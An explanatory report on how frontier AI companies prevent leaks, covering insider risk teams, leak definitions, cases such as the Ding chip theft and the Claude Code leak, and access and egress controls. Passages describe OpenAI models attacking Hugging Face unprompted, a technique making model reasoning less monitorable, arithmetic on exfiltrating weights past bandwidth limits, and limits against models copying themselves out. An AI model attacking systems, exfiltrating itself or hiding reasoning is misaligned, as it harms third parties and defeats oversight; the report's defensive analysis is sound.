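# How frontier AI companies try to stop leaks: internal security teams, classification and employee dissent

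## What frontier AI companies keep secret and which teams protect it

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Like drug makers and chip designers, they depend partly on knowledge that outsiders lack, and rivals, foreign governments and journalists all want some of it. That knowledge often leaks most easily through insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access, including employees, contractors and partners' staff. OpenAI alone had roughly 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to *OpenAI*, an organisation chart for the technology news site The Information (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026). To protect their information, the companies employ security engineers, guards, lawyers and a specialised insider risk team, which prevents, detects and investigates harm that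 insiders do on purpose or by accident. Some insiders also know things about the models' dangers that the public does not, so measures against spies can also affect people who want to give a warning.

The secrecy is fairly new. OpenAI's founders promised to encourage researchers to publish papers and code when they announced the organisation in December 2015. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in an open paper. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and in 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2 for some months because it feared misuse. In 2020 it still published GPT-3's size and a long account of its training, but it sold access to the model instead of releasing it. The clearest break came in March 2023, when OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware, data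 and training method out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. Companies have since released some smaller models openly, but the developers of the best American models now normally withhold these details. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company is withholding a particular detail for competitive or safety reasons.

### What each secret is worth

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. They are expensive to produce, and the files are large. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, or about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The leading American companies no longer publish such counts, but Kimi K2, a Chinese model that anyone may download, has about a trillion weights, or roughly a terabyte at one byte each. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, but sending it over a one-gigabit connection takes a little more than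 two hours, which gives egress control (a limit or check on data leaving the network) a chance to catch it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Someone who stole a model like it would avoid that expense, could remove its safeguards, and could keep the copy permanently. The copy's value would still be limited, because running a large model for many users takes a great many chips and the thief would not get the developer's later improvements.

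Security specialists worry most about theft by foreign states. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. The panel rated a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets most important, and the ten highest-ranked ideas also included tamper-resistant hardware for holding weights. These rankings are informed opinion and don't measure how often attacks occur. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to frontier AI companies, and they disclose this conflict of interest at length.

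Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models. A method may fit in a paragraph, and an engineer who understands it can take that knowledge to their next employer. Rival laboratories have the most use for these secrets because they already have the chips and data to apply them. A secret method may not stay valuable for long, however. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and did not publish the training method. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had walled off the project's code, data and conversations from other teams. Whether or not anything leaked, OpenAI's lead lasted only about four months, until the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method with comparable results in January 2025.

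Source code holds many algorithmic secrets at once, in a form that a competitor could run. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that five unnamed people told Reuters OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was so dense that it may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main one does not contain the model weights.

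Product plans are short enough to leak in an email or a remark. When they do, the company loses the element of surprise and sometimes a negotiating position. In March 2026 The Information reported exclusively that Altman had just told his staff that OpenAI had finished the initial development of a model codenamed Spud and would close its video app Sora. A person familiar with the matter added that Walt Disney had dropped a planned $1 billion investment as a result. Journalists want this sort of news because readers and investors do. Financial information (revenue, computing bills, fundraising terms) interests much the same audience, and it has become more sensitive now that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public.

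Governments may want plans too. In October 2026 US federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and OpenAI engineer, on a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors say he hid a recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was allegedly in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer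 accused of planting bug in office* (2026). If these allegations are true, the target was executives' conversations, which encrypting the model weights would not have protected.

Keeping internal safety findings secret does not always serve the public. These findings range from a single test result to a long report on what a model will do when someone tries to misuse it. A finding that shows how to defeat a safeguard is useful to criminals, so the company and the public both benefit from keeping it secret. Their interests conflict when the finding is that a model failed a test, or that the company released it anyway. Disclosure then hurts the company's reputation and sales and perhaps leads to a lawsuit, but it gives customers and regulators information they could have used earlier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many details relevant to safety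 and security are legitimately confidential, but points out that outsiders who rely on public information cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. It proposes letting independent auditors see the confidential material and publish conclusions. Disputes over this kind of information can lead to dismissals. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information.

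No frontier AI company publishes an estimate of what losing any of these secrets would cost it. Most specialists judge weights to be the most important, with algorithmic secrets close behind, but they base this ranking more on reasoning than on known losses.

### Who does the protecting

Information security engineers protect computer systems by deciding which accounts can open them and watching for intruders. OpenAI's job notice for a senior technical programme manager lists insider threat, information security, physical security and information technology as separate disciplines that the manager must coordinate. OpenAI's Corporate Security team handles physical security for people, offices and major events, and the company's *Corporate Security Program Manager* lists Legal, Communications and human resources (HR) among the team's partners. Anthropic places its equivalent team, which also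 arranges protection for executives, inside its security department.

Lawyers write the confidentiality agreements, advise on what an investigator may do, and take over if a case goes to court. Communications staff give the company's public account of events. When Reuters asked OpenAI about the employees' complaints, a spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". Less visibly, research managers choose who joins a project and which results are published, and so determine how many people know a secret. Those choices can matter more than anything an investigator does later, but almost no public documents describe how managers make them.

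Security measures slow work down. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. The five people who spoke to Reuters said that some staff had taken their worries to top leaders and the board, and came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. These five sources are unnamed, and some may hold grudges, but DePue made much the same complaint under his own name.

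### The insider risk investigator

The companies describe this job almost only in recruitment notices. One of the fullest is Anthropic's 2026 notice for an *Insider Risk Investigator*, with a salary of $245,000 to $305,000. The work starts with alerts. One system collects logs from across the company, another flags sensitive files leaving it, and a third learns each account's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. If an engineer's account opens several hundred documents from a project the engineer does not work on, for example, the investigator first decides whether the alert deserves attention, since most odd behaviour has an ordinary explanation. If it does, the investigator reads the logs, consults IT, HR and Legal, interviews the employee and anyone else involved, and documents the case. Anthropic wants someone equally comfortable with log data and sensitive interviews, and expects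 the investigator to use its AI model, Claude, to speed up the analysis.

Investigators also assess outside threats aimed at employees, and Anthropic favours applicants with a background in counterintelligence, the work of detecting foreign spies. Investigators train staff too, because some of the harm they try to prevent comes from carelessness.

In a 2025 notice titled *Insider Risk Investigator*, Anthropic said the team protected its intellectual property and trade secrets. It wanted a specialist who could extract evidence from phones and computers and prepare reports for legal proceedings. By 2026 the team's stated remit had widened to "our people, our data, and our infrastructure". In an August 2026 notice under the same title, Anthropic added posts in Boston and Washington and asked for at least a year or two in the private sector, which makes most sense if many applicants come from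 government.

OpenAI's job notices describe similar work. One version of its *Insider Risk Investigator* notice placed the job in Corporate Security and tied it to OpenAI's "commitment to the White House". This evidently refers to the voluntary promises of July 2023, in which leading AI companies promised to invest in insider threat safeguards for unreleased weights. Another version, online by May 2024, listed the same duties under the Security team. A later notice with the same title, online by January 2025, omits the White House commitment and adds reports and briefings for senior management.

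Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published whom its insider risk investigator reports to. Anthropic's job notices differ slightly on where the work sits. One for a senior programme manager groups insider risk with the Detection & Response organisation, while the investigator's own notice lists Detection and Response as one of several teams to work with. At OpenAI, it would be natural for the team to report to the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, formerly of the data company Palantir, but the company has not said whether it does. The Information reported that Altman told staff in March 2026 that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres.

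Two unnamed people told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, has since taken charge of an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. One of them said that in August he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure. If these accounts are right, OpenAI has committed a large share of its staff to the effort and put it under an executive whose main job is releasing products.

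Who investigators report to matters for dissent as well as efficiency. An investigator may have to look into a disclosure that embarrasses the managers who receive the findings, and neither company has published a rule for that situation.

### The 2025 dismissals at OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider risk team. The Information broke the story and OpenAI confirmed it, according to Zafar's summary on the technology site Wccftech, *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI said it needed to adapt to a wider set of threats as it grew. Zafar writes both that OpenAI fired the staff, which suggests wrongdoing, and that it laid them off, which suggests a reorganisation. OpenAI's explanation fits a reorganisation. Zafar doesn't say how many people were dismissed or give their side of the story.

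Zafar discusses the episode alongside a rule the outgoing Biden administration issued that January, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced American models. The US government warned at the time that stolen weights could be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". The timing made the dismissals look odd, but Zafar's account does not connect them to the rule, which the Trump administration dropped in May.

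OpenAI was still recruiting for insider-threat work in 2026. Its *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* would write detection rules, automate investigations from start to finish and supply evidence to HR, Legal and other investigators. Another notice, for a *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator*, describes a new investigative group covering unreleased products and confidential hardware. Its investigators would pursue suspected leaks through badge records, device logs, shipping data and the metadata of staff communications. The post pays $288,000 to $425,000 plus shares. The company has also advertised for a senior global security investigator to lead long and complex cases.

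These notices fit OpenAI's explanation, since a company that makes hardware has to worry about suppliers and factories as well as researchers. But they are thin evidence, because a recruitment notice describes the work a company hopes someone will do and is written to attract applicants. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the size of its insider risk team, how many investigations it opens a year, what is enough to open one, or how many end with the employee cleared.

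## What counts as a leak

A leak is the passing of non-public company information to someone the company has not authorised to have it. An engineer who repeats what is in a published paper is not leaking, nor is one who shows test results to an auditor the company has cleared to see them. Sending the same results to a friend at another laboratory is a leak, even if the friend is discreet. Attaching them to the wrong email is also a leak, because the definition does not depend on motive. A leak may do a great deal of good, and the law sometimes forbids the company to punish it.

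Companies and journalists use "leak" for events that have little in common. Whether a disclosure is a leak depends largely on who receives the information and whether anyone authorised its release. The content, the discloser's intent and the resulting harm or benefit affect how serious the leak is, though intent and effect are often hard to establish.

| Kind of event | Recipient | Authorised? | Usual content | Intent | Usual effect |
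|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft for a rival or a state | The thief, then a competitor or government | No | Designs, code, methods | Money, a job, loyalty | Company loses part of its lead |
| Disclosure to the press | A journalist, then everyone | No, unless the company arranged it | Plans, disputes, safety findings | Mixed | Embarrassment; the public learns something |
| Unauthorised sharing with outside researchers | A few specialists | Often disputed | Drafts, test results | Feedback or scrutiny | Little commercial loss; sometimes better research |
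| Accidental exposure | Anyone who finds it | No | Whatever someone misfiled | None | Ranges from trivial to irreversible |
| Intrusion by outsiders (not a leak) | The intruder | No | Whatever the intruder can reach | Theft, curiosity | Often unknown for years |
| Whistleblowing | Managers, a regulator, sometimes the press | Inside the company, usually yes | Evidence of danger or wrongdoing | To stop harm | Possible correction; cost to the company |

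An intrusion is not a leak under this definition because nobody inside passes anything on, although it can do as much damage. Whistleblowing overlaps with other categories. Reporting a danger to the board through an approved channel is not a leak, but taking the same evidence to a regulator without permission is, although US law protects some disclosures of that kind.

### The theft of Google's chip designs

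Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019, is the clearest example of theft. He took more than two thousand confidential pages between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). The pages described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models: its Tensor Processing Unit chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

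According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to his personal Google Cloud account. The stolen files were still on Google's servers, but in an account he controlled. In mid-2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own. He told potential investors he could copy and adapt Google's technology to build his own AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

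Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which also requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence about the Chinese government, and upheld the others. His ruling said the trial evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The espionage counts, the most serious half of the case, depended on what Ding intended or knew, and the government could not prove that even with an application in which he offered to help China reach an international level of computing power.

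Each remaining count carried up to ten years. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The executive branch evidently takes the case more seriously than the judge did. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), including five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

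Ding's case does not fit the definition of a leak neatly. In its account of the trial, the Justice Department does not say that he gave the files to anyone else. He had permission to read at least some of the material at work, and he sent the files to himself. This counts as a leak only if authorisation depends on where and why someone holds information as well as who they are, as it normally does under company rules. Criminal liability does not depend on this question, because taking a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit is an offence whether or not the thief delivers it.

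Ding's lawyers also argued that the documents were not trade secrets, and that prosecutors and Google were turning the company's rules for employees into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). "You can be a bad employee," one of them told the jury. US law defines a trade secret more narrowly than most companies define confidential information. The information must have economic value because others do not know it, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The jury found that Google's documents met that test. Marking a document "internal only" does not by itself make it a trade secret, though posting it online might still break a company rule.

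### Lawsuits between AI companies

Rivals usually fight over departing employees in civil court. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving to join OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging a wider campaign to obtain source code and data-centre know-how by hiring people who had it. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to file a new version. She concluded that xAI had described misconduct by former employees without alleging facts to show that OpenAI had encouraged it or used what they took.

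Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, brought a similar suit in September 2025 against its competitor Mercor and a salesman whom Mercor had hired. It alleged that he took more than 100 documents about customers. In both disputes the plaintiff could point to copied files. Theft is much harder to prove when a researcher leaves with only a good understanding of a training method, because employees may take their general skills to a new job and a court has to decide where those skills end and the secret begins. California, where most of these companies are based, also refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements.

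### The intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known tie to a foreign government.

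The public learned of this only in July 2024, when Cade Metz reported it in The New York Times, citing two anonymous sources. By the definition above, the disclosure was a leak but the intrusion was not. The disclosure hurt OpenAI mostly by damaging its reputation. It was useful to outsiders because governments were then deciding how far to trust AI companies to guard their own models, and OpenAI's executives had judged on their own whether the breach mattered to national security. They may have judged correctly, but nobody outside the company could check for more than a year.

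### Anthropic's accidents of March 2026

Accidental leaks can expose as much as deliberate ones. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that in late March 2026 Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to the public through its website management system. The files included images, PDFs and details of an exclusive event for chief executives. A draft blog post in the files described an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, and the cybersecurity risks it posed. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers and called it "a step change", according to Fortune (2026).

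A few days later Anthropic leaked the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool. Nolan (2026) covers both incidents in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. Software companies usually scramble such code before they distribute it, but version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that lets a reader undo the scrambling. The map pointed to an archive of the code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Chaofan Shou found it and posted the discovery on X. DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* counts more than 512,000 lines of code in about 1,900 files, and says that people had copied the code over 40,000 times on GitHub, the code-sharing site, by the time Anthropic removed it. The archive did not include the weights of the model behind the tool, but it showed competitors dozens of features that Anthropic had apparently finished and not yet released.

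Anthropic told Axios that this was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (*Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). The distinction is fair if "breach" means that an intruder got in. It was still a leak, though unintended, and a larger one than many that lead to dismissals. The code was mainly of interest to programmers and rivals, whereas the accidentally released draft about Mythos gave the public early notice of a model whose hacking ability Anthropic considered serious enough to limit its release in April.

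### The article about Astra

One disclosure can expose both a trade secret and a safety problem. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* described how OpenAI had improved its forthcoming model Astra with a technique called recurrent depth, which left less of the model's "thinking" visible.

An ordinary language model passes data once through a stack of layers for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. A model with recurrent depth passes the data through the same layers several times for each token. A Google paper of 2025 found that a model with *k* layers, looped *L* times, can approach an ordinary model with *k* × *L* layers on many reasoning tasks, without the extra weights. This result, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) described in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), was public long before Astra.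 The secret was that OpenAI was using the method in a leading model. Knowing this still helps competitors, who can now invest in the approach with less fear that it will fail at scale.

The safety problem comes from the same loops. Reasoning models normally write out their working in words, called a chain of thought, and companies check this text for signs that a model is doing something unauthorised. The loops instead use numbers that people cannot read in that way. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called OpenAI's choice "potentially reckless" (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Other experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might take the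 method much further.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He and several colleagues complained that The Information had caused undue alarm, because OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. They had some grounds for this, since 凤凰网 told its readers that Astra's thinking had become completely invisible, which goes well beyond what Kahn describes. But *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report how well others can monitor their models. The European Union's code of practice calls for companies to report this to its AI Office, so it is hard to argue that the subject is purely a commercial secret.

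The public perhaps gained less from the article than it first seems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, contains about 27 pages on monitorability. OpenAI can hardly have done those tests in the few days after the story appeared, so it was evidently going to publish results anyway. The article added the likely reason Astra was harder to monitor. On 9 September Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, asked Altman in a letter what OpenAI had done to assess whether "recurrent depth" would affect oversight of its agents. Without the article, he might have known that Astra was harder to monitor but not what to ask about. If an insider gave The Information the story without permission, it was a leak with a real commercial cost and a moderate public benefit. How to weigh the two depends on how likely one thinks it is that models will hide dangerous reasoning.

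### Why distillation is not a leak

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's abilities for a fraction of the cost. Nobody passes on weights, code or an unpublished method, and the answers are what the company sells to its customers. A customer who uses them to build a competitor may break the terms of service, and one who opens accounts under false names may commit fraud. In both cases, the company still chose to send the answers to that customer, even if it was misled about who the customer was.

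OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and it repeated the accusation to a US congressional committee in February 2026. That same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately train its reasoning model R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some text generated by OpenAI's models. Both accounts could be partly true, and the American companies have not released the logs that would let outsiders judge.

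Extracting a model's hidden reasoning is a borderline case. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's chain of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Someone who tricks a model into printing the hidden text obtains non-public information without permission, but no insider has passed it on, so this resembles an intrusion more than a leak.

The dispute still affected employees. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal security faster after DeepSeek's release, with stricter rules on which staff could see what. Such rules do not stop a customer from collecting a model's answers. They make sense as protection for secrets that distillation cannot reveal, which matter more once a competitor is close behind, but they burden employees who had no part in the outsider's conduct.

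### Where the definition runs out

In the hardest cases, the parties agree on who spoke to whom but disagree about whether it was permitted. OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter from the researchers, which says that Mikita Balesni, another of the three, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. METR plainly had permission to receive some information, but whether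 that covered what the researchers shared depends on the exact policy, their instructions and the messages themselves, none of which OpenAI discussed in its statement.

"Non-public" can be just as hard to define. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for an alleged leak, but he says the document he shared contained nothing non-public. Zvi Mowshowitz repeats this claim in *OpenAI #8* and warns that it is only one side of the story. A document can also reveal something non-public by combining facts that are all available somewhere. The Astra case raises a similar difficulty. Anyone could read about recurrent depth, so a researcher who praised the idea at a conference would have leaked nothing unless the audience could tell the reason for the praise.

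Whether a disclosure counts as a leak can also depend on the seniority of the person who makes it. While rebutting the story about Astra, Pachocki wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's most advanced models was at most about twice that of GPT-4. This was a new technical detail about an unreleased model, but he was the chief scientist, so the disclosure was presumably authorised, or became so when nobody objected. A junior engineer who posted the same sentence a week earlier would have risked an investigation. There is nothing improper in this difference, because a company has to let somebody speak for it.

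The company therefore has a great deal of discretion. It writes the policy, grants the permissions (often informally), investigates the suspected leak and chooses the penalty. In Ding's case a jury and a judge reviewed the company's claims about its secrets, and half the charges failed. A company can normally dismiss an employee without any such review beforehand. Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid. Safety researchers talk to outsiders as part of their work, so many of them will probably break a broadly worded rule at some point, and the company can choose which of them to pursue.

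## Limits on access, on data leaving the network, and on publication

Dismissing or prosecuting a leaker does not make the information secret again, so companies also work to prevent leaks. They restrict who can see a secret, what data can leave the network and what staff may publish. These restrictions protect large files much better than ideas, and most also slow down people who don't intend to leak anything.

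### Tenting and isolated systems

"Tenting" is OpenAI's name for compartmentalisation, the practice of showing each person only what their work requires. The Financial Times described it in July 2025, citing several people close to the company, and most public accounts of it go back to that article. While OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1 in 2024, under the codename Strawberry, only employees whom the company had "read in" could see the project's code and data. McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only cleared employees could discuss Strawberry in shared office spaces, so they had to know whether a colleague was cleared before mentioning it.

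The company also put fingerprint scanners on sensitive areas and kept some of its technology on computers that never connect to the internet. Other internal systems could connect only where someone had explicitly approved it. Most office networks instead allow every connection that isn't on a block list, which a thief can get around by registering a new web address in minutes. The Decoder, in *OpenAI is ramping up security*, reported that the purpose was to protect model weights. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, the tightening began in 2024, before DeepSeek's release, and included stricter vetting of staff.

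Tenting made ordinary work harder. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Evidently, an engineer who needed one dataset from a project had to join the whole project or do without. The same person said that OpenAI later began giving people access to the particular things they needed, which SiliconANGLE also reported. That is an improvement, but someone has to decide what each person needs and revise the decision whenever projects change. No published account estimates how much time this takes.

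A tent also keeps out people who might find faults. A colleague on another team may have seen the same failure before, or might spot a badly designed safety test, but cannot point this out without knowing that the project exists. This missing criticism goes unnoticed, unlike a delay, which managers can measure. A small tent also makes critics easier to identify, because if a journalist learns a fact that only thirty people knew, an investigator can start with those thirty.

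Anthropic makes a partial exception for information about danger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to show at least 200 employees its full Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. All staff with regular company clearance see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic points out that people who have read the full report can object if the public version leaves out something important. OpenAI makes a weaker promise in its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. Employees may ask for a summary of test results, with exceptions for highly sensitive information, but they have to know that there is something to ask about.

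It is unclear how much of OpenAI's work happens in tents. OpenAI may put a few projects in tents and leave the rest fairly open. That would fit the Financial Times article, the complaint to Reuters about a single large code repository, and OpenAI's reply that much of its most sensitive work sits elsewhere. It would also limit the damage to collaboration.

### Barriers around the weights

Companies can restrict access to model weights even further, so that almost nobody handles the files. One of the more detailed public plans is Anthropic's from October 2024, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the plan non-binding but said that many of the measures were already in place.

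Under this plan, nobody has permanent, high-level access to the weights. An engineer who needs them writes a justification, confirms their identity with a physical security key and waits for another employee to approve the request. The system then grants temporary access with only the permissions the job requires. An outsider who has stolen the engineer's password still lacks the key and the colleague's approval. An engineer who wants to steal the weights has to give a false reason to someone who may know enough to doubt it.

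The programs that train and run a model read its weights constantly, so anyone who can quietly change those programs could make them send a copy elsewhere without getting approval for access. Anthropic therefore planned to require a second person to review changes to production code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly calls for several people to approve any change to critical infrastructure.

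Anthropic also planned to restrict every employee's computer to approved software. This would block a malicious program hidden in a free plug-in, or a file-copying tool an employee brought from home. Researchers dislike such rules because they often want to try new software the day it appears. To make up for this, Anthropic said it would give them convenient tools for working on a model without touching the weights directly. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company announced that it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval, a restriction to approved software, and early limits on outgoing bandwidth.

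OpenAI gives less detail. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says the company encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and controls access with measures such as multi-party approval and detailed logs. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless without the keys, but it protects less against someone who can reach a machine while the model is running, because the chips normally need the weights in unencrypted form.

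Two-person approval works only if the second person pays attention. Someone who receives twenty reasonable requests a day will probably stop reading them closely, especially when the colleague asking is senior or in a hurry. Two people working together can defeat the rule, and perhaps an administrator of the approval system can too. Still, the rule would have made theft harder for someone acting alone, like Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who spent about a year copying files to his own account without needing anyone else's approval.

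### What egress limits can and cannot stop

Egress control uses the size of the weights against the thief. Take a model with one trillion parameters, or weights, stored at two bytes each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

Suppose the company lets no more than 1 megabyte a second out of the network that holds them:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

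Copying the same file over an open one-gigabit connection would take about four and a half hours. At a limit of 1 megabyte a second, the thief has to use the connection's full capacity continuously for more than three weeks, which gives security staff that long to notice. A thief who sent only 10 kilobytes a second to avoid attention would need over six years, by which time the model would be worth very little.

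The thief can speed this up by rounding each weight to half a byte, which usually lowers the model's quality somewhat but shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes and the transfer to about six days. If the limit applies to each machine separately, ten machines can each send a tenth of the file and finish in about 14 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to all data leaving the site, including data on disks that people carry out, which network controls cannot detect.

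The other difficulty is that the company's product is data leaving the network. Altman said in February 2024 that OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day. At roughly six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes a day, so 2 terabytes was a little more than three days of output even then. A thief who controlled enough of the machines that answer customers could try to disguise weights as answers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, has argued since 2024 for upload limits on the data centres that hold weights, partly as a defence against models that might try to copy themselves out. Such limits are easiest to apply in research clusters, which don't serve customers.

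Limiting transfer speed does much less to stop someone from sending out a short description of a new training method. A note of 5 kilobytes holds about 800 words, and at 1 megabyte a second it leaves in 5 milliseconds. To delay it by even one minute, the company would have to cut the limit to about 80 bytes a second, which is too slow for ordinary email. Source code falls between model weights and the note in size, but much closer to the note. At 40 bytes a line, the 512,000 lines of Claude Code that Anthropic published by accident would come to about 20 megabytes and take about 20 seconds to send.

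Egress limits can protect weights, but they do almost nothing for algorithmic secrets. Software that scans outgoing messages for sensitive text may catch a careless employee or a thief who attaches the original document, but it cannot catch a photograph of a screen or a conversation over dinner. To protect algorithmic secrets, a company depends on controls over people: how many know them, how carefully the company chose those people, what they have signed and whether they want to stay. These controls also weigh most heavily on employees who want to warn someone, because a warning is usually about as short as a note describing an algorithmic secret.

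### Keeping the models in

Companies now use network isolation to contain their own models as well as to stop thieves. After several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company has since isolated riskier work from the internet, with new barriers designed so that breaking into one program or supporting service would not be enough to get out. OpenAI also reduced the permanent privileges in its research systems and removed some services that different projects had shared.

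OpenAI says that meeting these standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and a significant amount of work on its new model Astra was waiting to move to the secure systems. Isolation caused only part of the delay, since new monitoring and further tests of the models' behaviour also contributed. OpenAI also had reason to appear careful just after an embarrassing incident. Even so, its account is better evidence of how much isolation hinders research than the anonymous complaints about tenting, because the company was describing its own losses.

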